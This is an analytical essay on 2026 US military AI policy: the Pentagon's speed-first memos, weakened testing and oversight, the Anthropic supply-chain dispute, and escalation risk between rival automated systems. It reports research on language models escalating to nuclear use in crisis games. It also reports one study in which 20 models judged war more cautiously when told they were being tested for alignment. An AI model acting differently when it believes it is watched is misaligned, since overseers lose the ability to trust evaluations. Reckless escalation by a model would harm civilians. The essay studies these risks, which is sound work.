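The Department of War's AI strategy memo (2026), which Hegseth signed on January 9, orders the military to become an "AI-first" force. Hegseth writes in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, a term AI researchers use for how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. He therefore accepts that some systems will reach troops before anyone is sure they will do what commanders want.

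Hegseth describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future, and says the faster learner will win. He thinks commercial models improve too quickly for the military to use ones that are months old. He also argues that early use makes systems better, because operators report faults within days and developers can send updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". These are reasons to value speed, but they don't show that it outweighs the risk from imperfectly aligned systems. The memo doesn't estimate how much harm a month's delay would do or how often an imperfectly aligned system would cause harm.

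Several orders put this judgment into practice. The Pentagon's AI office must get the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release. Staff must eliminate "blockers" in areas such as testing and authorisations to operate, and must weigh risks "as if we were at war". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The AI office must also report every month on how fast its main projects are deploying, but the memo doesn't require a matching count of failures.

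The board's power is broad because the department wrote many of its AI procedures itself. Federal law requires operational testing of major weapons, but the requirement for a second set of test data that only testers can see comes from a department manual. The memo doesn't require the board to publish its waivers or report them to Congress.

The 30-day target is also much faster than the schedule Congress set for assessing models. The team that Section 1533 created has until June 2027 to finish its assessment framework, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, so a powerful model used by a small targeting staff might not qualify. A model released this month could be on military networks in January, and several successors could replace it before the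 framework is finished. Thirty days may be enough to repeat an automated set of tests, but not to find out how an agent's memory changes its behaviour over several months.

Hegseth's memo on counter-drone weapons, signed on September 28, 2026, is a more detailed example of shortened checks. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists the changes. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates new risk. When tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while the paperwork continues. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

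Much of this is sensible, because drones can kill soldiers while a jammer awaits approval, and a second review of the same jammer in the same role adds little. But anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force. ExecutiveGov mentions no such duty for approvals, so approving is the easier choice.

### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

President Trump extended this approach to the intelligence agencies on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for frontier models to reach national security staff "without delay". It gives agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so they can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies. Trump justified this by saying that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" and left agencies dependent on single suppliers, while rivals deployed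 AI with little regard for human oversight.

NSPM-11 covers testing more fully than Hegseth's memo. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help with the problem, described in the section on testing, of a supplier replacing a model after it has been tested.

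Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly agencies will apply these duties, because part of the policy is in a classified annex and agencies will publish the test methods only "where appropriate". In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismisses the memorandum's promises on constitutional rights and privacy as lip service.

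### Waivers of Directive 3000.09

The directive on autonomous weapons has its own waiver. In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior officials who would normally review a weapon can ask the deputy secretary to waive the requirements, although lawyers must still review the weapon. An exception is reasonable, because a force under attack may need a weapon sooner than three officials can study it. But "urgent" is hard to limit in a department that has orders to treat risk as it would in wartime. The deputy secretary also receives the monthly progress reports under the January strategy, and so is regularly reminded of the case for speed.

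Section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. In it, the department must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. Earlier acts required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and annual reports until the end of 2029.

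Congress therefore learns of a waiver only after the deputy secretary has granted it, and the notice gives the committees no power to block it. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the department doesn't have to send another notice if a waiver lasts longer than first estimated. They recommend requiring a second notice in such cases, and regular updates on waivers that have no end date. Without these, an emergency exception could last for years with little scrutiny.

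The directive may soon change. The military's revised targeting doctrine, according to NDTV, warns that fast-moving wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in May 2026 that the directive needed updating. NSPM-11 then set a 90-day deadline, which ran out on September 3, and required annual reviews after that. As of early December, the 2023 version appears to be the latest one available to the public.

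A revision could strengthen the directive, for instance by covering software that proposes targets, or widen the exemptions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. Congress may also set its own terms. The House draft of the next defence authorisation act would require procedures for identifying the commander or operator who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force by an autonomous system. The Senate draft is much more detailed but does not directly address waivers.

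### Too few people to apply the rules

A procedure can also weaken without any change to its text. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office in 1983 to judge new weapons independently of the people developing them. In May 2025, Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. The department said that a review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

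The office mainly supervises the services' own test organisations, so the cuts do not halve the amount of testing the military does. But supervisors with less time will probably question fewer test plans, even though there is more to question when a system uses AI.

The Pentagon team that promotes responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told the Government Accountability Office that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. A council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

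The shortage affects projects directly. KJZZ reports that four of the ten project officials who answered the auditors' survey said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Some wanted more access to people who understood the principles. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding, so the officials had not necessarily broken any rules.

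This evidence partly supports the enforcement view, since better staffing might have fixed some of the problems without a new rule. But enforcement depends on officials to apply existing rules, and here their leaders chose to have fewer officials.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The January memo also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The department had already been arguing with Anthropic over such a clause for months. According to Anthropic's court petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government, and that September it insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous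 warfare.

The talks collapsed in February 2026, when Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give up the two limits. On March 4, Hegseth notified the company that it was a supply-chain risk under two laws. Officials had normally kept that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The designation stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but the department still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war.

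Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one. She found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising it, and had no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

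On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to block tasks the department considered authorised. The two judges had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case but held that the law they were applying did not require a bad motive.

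Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have decided by early December. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the surviving designation keeps Claude out of contractors' defence work but does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

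### Safeguard or intrusion

The Pentagon's case begins with accountability for the use of force. Voters choose a president, who commands the armed forces through civilian and military leaders. All of them must obey the law, and a software company has no place in that chain of command. If its model can refuse a lawful task in the middle of an operation, a commander can't rely on it when planning. Michael made a practical version of this argument on television in November, saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much of what the department's suppliers do. Those limits are broader than the two in Anthropic's petition, so he may have been describing the company's general terms of service.

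The appeals court relied on Anthropic's influence over Claude. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The judges found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. The department could reduce this risk by testing each new version before accepting it, but tests might miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual situations.

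Anthropic replies that an open restriction is the opposite of sabotage, because the customer knows about it and can buy something else. The legal dispute is partly about the phrase "otherwise manipulate", which follows hostile acts such as sabotage in the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The majority read this phrase broadly enough to cover a company's control of its own product. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In its petition, Anthropic warns that the majority's reading would give the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

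Anthropic also argues that Hegseth denied it the required notice and chance to respond before the designation. According to the petition, the majority considered any such failure harmless because a response would not have changed the decision. Courts often overlook harmless errors, but an official who has already made up his mind could use the same reasoning to excuse skipping almost any check.

A supplier's limit can help contain risks. It comes from outside the chain of command, so pressure on an officer to approve a strike doesn't weaken it. A limit trained into the model can also work even if nobody notices an attempt to break it. But the supplier usually can't see the operation and may misjudge what the operation needs. The limit also disappears when the customer changes supplier. Most of Claude's classified work has already moved to other models, and Anthropic's two limits no longer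 apply to that work. Congress could write the same limits into law, which would bind every supplier and commander and let elected representatives change them.

NSPM-11 makes the government's position general policy. Freedberg (2026) interprets the memo partly as a response to this dispute in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. The memo requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's policies. The first requirement protects troops from losing a tool in combat. The second may reduce safety, since a supplier often knows its model's weaknesses best and now has more reason to keep quiet about a task the model can't do reliably.

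### When fielding early is worth the risk

Suppose that fielding a system now, instead of waiting for more tests, brings a gain of 5 units and adds a 1% chance of losing 1,000. The units could be lives or money, as long as both sides of the comparison use the same ones. The expected loss is

0.01 × 1,000 = 10,

which is twice the gain, so waiting is right. Now suppose that the person deciding bears only a fifth of the loss, because most of it would fall on civilians, allies or a successor in the same post. That person counts an expected loss of 2 against a gain of 5, and fields the system. In general, someone who bears a share s of the loss will field whenever

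G > s × p × L,

where G is the gain, p the added chance of disaster and L its size. With s at one fifth, any gain between 2 and 10 leads to the wrong decision, even if the decision-maker is honest and has the numbers right.

A department may not learn from experience that this is a mistake. If it took 20 independent gambles of this kind, it would have about an 82% chance of avoiding disaster every time. In that case it would have gained 100 units and have a clean record, although the expected loss was 200 units.

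Supporters of speed would say that the gain is much larger than 5. Delay can lead to deaths. For example, in February 2005, Marines in Iraq asked for more than 1,000 vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. The Pentagon began large-scale purchases only in 2007, after Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicles a top priority, and its inspector general later criticised the slow response. The researchers Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan have since argued that the vehicles saved no more lives than cheaper armoured ones, so claims about the benefits of speed need evidence too.

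With a gain of 15 units, fielding early is better than waiting even for someone who counts the whole expected loss of 10. Deterrence could raise the gain further. If falling visibly behind a rival made a war costing 3,000 units half a percentage point more likely, preventing that would be worth

0.005 × 3,000 = 15.

Added to the original 5, this brings the total gain to 20, twice the expected loss.

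Officials can also be too cautious. An authorising official whom superiors blame only for breaches may count the full expected loss of 10 but only a fifth of a 15-unit gain. That official weighs a gain of 3 against a loss of 10 and waits, although fielding is right because the full gain exceeds the loss. Hegseth's monthly speed reports and signed refusals are aimed at this caution. They would help if officials counted the whole gain as well as the whole loss, but officials judged only on speed may start to neglect the loss.

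The case for waiting also depends on how many dangerous faults further tests would find. The 1% in the example is the risk that those tests would remove. If understaffed testers would find only three in ten of the faults, fielding the system early would add 0.3 percentage points of risk. The expected loss would then fall to 3, and a gain of 5 would justify fielding the system early. Cutting the test office therefore weakens the case for waiting without making the system safer.

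The right deadline depends mainly on what the system does. For software that fills in travel forms, the worst loss might be 100 units, which makes the expected loss 1 and early use easy to justify. For software that proposes targets or assesses missile warnings, the worst loss might be 10,000. At the same odds, the expected loss would be 100, so even a gain of 20 would be far too small. But the January memo sets the same 30-day target for the latest models across the force. A revised memo could keep that target for office work and base the date for targeting and warning systems on test results.

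Of the benefits of fielding AI faster, deterrence is the hardest to estimate, because a rival that sees American forces speed up may do the same. Both sides would then take the extra risk without gaining an advantage.

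## When the systems of rival states interact

When rival states rush to field automated systems, the safety of each system comes to depend on an opposing system that its own testers have never seen. A navy can authorise its defence software, test it against hundreds of simulated threats and have lawyers review it, but it can't test it against the rival's actual system. Its testers have to use a simulated opponent based on intelligence reports. The rival hides the details that matter most, because anyone who knew exactly what makes a defence system fire could provoke it or evade it.

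Suppose system A answers a hostile act with a times the force it met, and system B with b times. Each full round then multiplies the force by

a × b,

so the exchange dies out if the product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A's designers choose 0.9 and can honestly call their system restrained, since it always returns less than it received. If B's figure is 1.3, each round multiplies the force by 1.17, and after ten rounds it is almost five times what it was at the start. Nobody at A's test range could have measured the 1.3. Real systems don't follow fixed ratios, and they run out of ammunition, but with them too the outcome depends on both sides' rules.

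### An exchange in a strait

Suppose a destroyer from country A sails past a coastal battery belonging to its rival, country B. Each has an automated defence system that has passed all of its own country's tests and reviews, and an officer supervises it.

- **0 seconds.** Wind pushes one of the destroyer's surveillance drones towards the coast. B's radar switches from searching to tracking.
- **2 seconds.** The destroyer's system classifies the tracking beam as preparation to fire and jams the radar.
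- **6 seconds.** B's system treats the jamming as the start of an attack and launches two armed drones to find the jammer. Both officers get an alert.
- **25 seconds.** The destroyer's system shoots down the armed drones.
- **30 seconds.** B's system fires two anti-ship missiles, which will arrive in about a minute.
- **45 seconds.** Both officers have read the alert, studied the screen and concluded that this is a mistake. Both press stop.

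Until the 30-second mark, the officers could have ended the exchange with the loss of two drones. After that, human intervention comes too late. B's officer can't recall the missiles. A stop button works only on one's own side's weapons, so A's officer would only make things worse by switching off the system that might intercept the missiles.

If a missile hits, A's government will learn that B fired on its ship, and B's government will learn that A blinded its radar and destroyed its drones. Both reports will be true, and the leaders may then order further strikes, with humans making every decision and following every procedure.

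Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives reasons to expect more caution than this. Militaries want their systems to work, and leaders dislike limiting their own options, so they have good reason not to let software decide to fire on a crewed ship. Those reasons are weaker for jamming and drone launches, which look minor and which a commander may gladly automate. In the strait, those minor steps used up the time the officers needed. Horowitz also writes that fast-moving conventional wars could make nuclear states more likely to launch on warning or delegate launch authority in advance.

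### The 2010 flash crash

Interactions between rival automated systems have been measured in financial markets. At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, an American mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

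The US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the sequence in a joint report that September. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The Dow Jones index fell to about 9% below the previous day's close, then recovered most of the loss within about 20 minutes. Researchers still disagree about how much each cause contributed, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that day. But most of the programs did roughly what their owners had designed them to do, and no firm could have tested its programs against those of its competitors, which were secret.

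The futures price stopped falling after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Such a pause, called a circuit breaker, works because every order passes through the exchange, which can stop all the traders at once. Nobody has that power over two rival militaries, and a hotline lets their leaders talk but doesn't stop either side's missiles.

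The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but no government could undo the sinking of a ship. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, even though they could demand every firm's records. Rival governments would have to judge an incident within hours, each with only its own logs.

Other differences make the military case less dangerous. Ships and missiles take time to move, stocks of weapons run out, and rival forces meet far less often than trading programs do. The crash shows that a harmful loop can form among programs whose owners never intended one, and that a pause of a few seconds may be enough to break it. Because of these differences, however, the crash can't show how likely an automated war is.

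### Crisis games between language models

Researchers have also had language models play the leaders of rival states. For *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put eight imaginary nations in a 14-turn game, with one turn per day. In each game, the same model controlled all eight nations, and each nation could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The games began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five models tested showed some form of escalation, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, escalated the most, according to the team's policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024).

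Those models are now obsolete, and users may be able to reduce the problem with simple changes. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful version with a small model, Mistral-7B. Asking it to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model, and a state can't add a de-escalation instruction to its rival's system.

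In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models in a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, 329 turns in all, as the leaders of two nuclear powers. On each turn, each player announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal gesture to complete surrender.

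The rules probably explain part of this. A player generally gained territory by choosing a more forceful action than its opponent, and a large enough lead won the game. Conceding brought no comparable benefit. Payne also based the two states on the early Cold War and gave one of them a leader with a high tolerance for risk. The 95% figure therefore applies only to these models under these rules and doesn't estimate what they would recommend to a real president.

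Payne's comparisons between games are more useful, because the rules stayed the same. In a scenario about defending an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini reached threats of all-out nuclear attack, and their game ended after 16 turns. Each pairing played only one game, so chance may explain some of the difference. Still, a tester who had only seen GPT-5.2 play against itself would have learned little about how the scenario could go.

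Past behaviour was also a poor guide to what a model would do next. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios' stories. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of bluffing or restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating attack.

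The games also included accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the player intended, and the opponent saw only the result. Full strategic nuclear war, the highest step, occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents that escalated already extreme choices by GPT-5.2. In one of those two, GPT-5.2 had described its planned strikes as "strictly limited" to military targets.

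A later and much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had less alarming results. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, although the models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

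Part of the gap between the two studies is arithmetic. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices by the two players together. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, then

1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 0.47,

so nuclear weapons would appear in almost half the games. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules, the different models and the pressure that builds up during a game.

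Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea, but about 10% when advising the United States. This difference isn't necessarily bias, since real states have different nuclear doctrines. Language may also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) for the finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

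Models' judgments about war also change when they are told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average fell from about 21 to about 7 when he added one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values, and the ratings fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the models before he added the sentence, and civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 afterward. A military that tells a model why it is being tested could therefore approve one that would weigh a real crisis quite differently.

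None of these games reproduces real command. A president has advisers, allies, intelligence from many sources and a reason to fear death. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with people playing the same game. The games are better suited to finding conditions that change a model's advice, such as a deadline or a different opponent. Staff who use a model for planning could then test it under those conditions, though they could test only their own side's model.

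### What rival governments have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some such commitment, according to Jensen and colleagues. These commitments don't cover false warnings or conventional clashes like the one in the strait. Kimball points out that the nuclear-armed states have never held sustained talks on how each would put the principle into practice. American and Chinese officials did resume talks on AI in May 2026, according to *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026).

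The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader. States that endorse it commit to testing military AI for clearly defined uses and to being able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Horowitz counts sixty endorsers, but China and Russia are not among them. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't provide for inspections. It mostly encourages friendly states to adopt good national procedures, which both sides in the strait had.

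The third international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a similar non-binding document at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024.

Only the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons might lead to binding law. They began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that the convention's 2021 review conference ended with a vague mandate and ten days of meetings for the following year.

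The next review conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The conference settled for two more years of work to "elaborate" a possible accord, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. A group of government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This is more than the 2021 conference achieved, because the group now has an instrument to draft.

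Supporters of a treaty could leave the consensus process and negotiate separately, as governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. The UN General Assembly, where one country can't block a vote, has repeatedly supported action. It adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). In October 2026, 163 states in one of its committees backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would not bind the states whose automated systems are most likely to interact.

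### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

Rivals have reduced a similar danger before, without a new organisation or much trust in each other. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships cut across each other's paths and aimed their guns at one another, while aircraft flew low over the decks. In May 1967, an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after passing close to an American aircraft carrier.

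The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It requires captains to stay clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby, and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at its ships. Each side gives advance notice of activities that could endanger shipping. The navies exchange information about incidents through their attachés, and officers meet every year to discuss how the agreement is working. The agreement does not limit how many ships or weapons either side has, and it created no inspectorate.

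The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones judged in 1985 that the agreement had been a quiet success. Horowitz more cautiously thinks it mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict. Relations between the two countries also improved in the early 1970s, so the agreement was not the only reason the risk fell. It also couldn't prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the Americans' right to sail there.

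It worked as well as it did largely because a captain could see from the bridge whether the other ship was obeying, without knowing what orders its crew had or how its weapons worked. The annual meetings also gave both navies a routine way to complain about a dangerous manoeuvre before it became a diplomatic crisis.

Horowitz proposes an autonomous incidents agreement on the same model, under which states would share information about autonomous systems, especially deployed ones. Some of the old rules would transfer easily, such as a minimum distance, which a radar operator can measure whether software or a sailor is steering a drone boat. Other parts would be harder to transfer, because outsiders can't see how much autonomy a craft has, and a government may struggle to convince its rival that a software fault was an accident. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime.

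### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that traditional arms control is unprepared for military AI. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Their argument is mainly about verification, which is how one state checks that another is keeping an agreement.

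They give an example from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. In their account, the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but the two carried different arrangements of warheads. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. Experts from both countries could repeat the measurement and agree on the result, and a state couldn't turn one missile into the other overnight.

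An inspector of military AI has no equivalent instrument. Two drones may differ only in a setting that requires a person to approve each shot, and their owner can change it after the inspector leaves. Building a missile takes a factory and months of work, but a navy can copy a program to a thousand drones in an afternoon. If the inspector recorded the software's fingerprint, the navy could install another version the next day. Even with full access to a model, nobody can yet reliably predict from its weights how it would behave in a crisis. Few militaries would grant such access anyway, because a rival could use it to look for weaknesses.

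Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem to biological weapons, which a 1972 convention bans. Governments have never agreed on an inspection system for the ban, partly because the same laboratory skills are used in medicine and warfare and the research has spread to so many places. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. A similar ban on a type of military AI could fail in the same way, since the same model may be used to help choose targets and to write routine letters.

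They suggest that states might limit computing power instead, because chips are physical objects and large data centres are hard to hide. The idea depends on their hypothesis that computing power is a better indicator of danger in military AI than in AI generally, which they propose to test. Even if they are right, a state could train a model in a civilian data centre and then run it on far less hardware. The limit would also need regular revision, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power.

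The argument is convincing for agreements that limit what a rival's AI can do, but Fujimoto and Benz go too far in suggesting that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if today's models were in military use. An agreement on minimum distances at sea would be enforceable, like the 1972 one, because each navy could see violations and respond. Fujimoto and Benz do recommend such confidence-building measures but classify them separately from traditional arms control, so the disagreement is partly about definitions.

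### Measures that need no inspection

Several measures could have helped in the strait without either side seeing the other's software. An agreed buffer zone would have kept the surveillance drone far enough away that the wind didn't matter. B's officers might have adjusted their radar settings for the drone if they had known about the flight in advance. A direct line between the two commanders would have been too slow to stop the missiles, but information shared over it could have reached both governments before they ordered more. Each of these measures reveals something about a navy's plans, so governments would have to decide how much to disclose.

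A state can also make its own system less likely to escalate, whatever its rival does. B could have required a 30-second wait before its battery fired on a crewed ship, and its officer would then have pressed stop in time. In the simple model at the start of this section, A could lower its response from 0.9 to 0.7. With B's response still at 1.3, each round would multiply the force by 0.91, and the exchange would die out. A wouldn't need to know B's exact figure, only that it was below about 1.4. Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear use. Such talks could help rivals adopt these kinds of limits together.

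If the attack is real, the enemy might destroy the battery during a 30-second wait, before it could fire. An enemy that learned of the delay would also plan around it. In Payne's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player and lost every game against the other two models, though the rules rewarded force. Each navy therefore has to weigh a lower chance of starting a war by mistake against a higher chance of being beaten in the first minute of a real one.

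## New institutions compared with extensions of existing ones

A government doesn't need to consult a rival to decide how long its coastal battery should wait before firing, but the answer will depend on who makes the decision. The commander who could lose the battery will want a shorter wait than the official who would have to explain an accidental war. Most of the gaps in the procedures described so far raise the same difficulty. New rules could fill many of these gaps, but somebody has to apply the rules to colleagues who want the system in service.

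Four properties affect whether an overseer can do this: independence from the system's users, access to information, technical skill, and power to stop a system. The overseer has to see the evidence of a fault, recognise it, report it despite pressure from the users, and get the system withdrawn. With an 80% chance of success at each step, it would stop a faulty system

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

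of the time, or 41%. A body with a 95% chance at each of the first three steps and only 10% at the last would succeed about 9% of the time. Perfecting the first three would raise that to 10%, while raising the last to 50% would bring it to 43%. The numbers are invented, but hiring more experts clearly does little for a body that users can ignore.

### The assessment team and its 500-user threshold

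Congress has already ordered one new oversight body, a cross-functional team that is supposed to write, by June 2027, a framework for assessing the department's AI models. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), requires the framework to include performance standards, testing procedures and documentation rules. The team must also match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the final use, and develop a process for reviewing and approving uses. That process could become a power to refuse uses, but the law sets no consequence for a failed assessment.

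The team should have good access to information, because its members come from the military services, the combatant commands and the offices that run the department's networks. The operational test office is not a required member, though the secretary may add it.

The team is weakest on independence. The Pentagon's chief AI officer leads it, and his office also runs Agent Network and has to get new models into use within 30 days. By law, the team's purpose includes enabling "rapid development or procurement" as well as evaluation. In Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*, the chief AI officer told Congress how his office equips the department's most demanding operational users. The department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November without changing its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Since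 August 2025 the office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. A warning from the office therefore now has to pass through one more layer of management.

The department had until June 1, 2026 to set up the team and then 30 days to brief Congress. It did not have to tell the public, and no public document appears to confirm that the team exists.

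The department must assess every "major" AI system by January 2028. A major system supports the department's operations or other work, has at least 500 users in the department each year, and is part of, or materially affects, an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. The definition excludes systems used only for research, development or testing.

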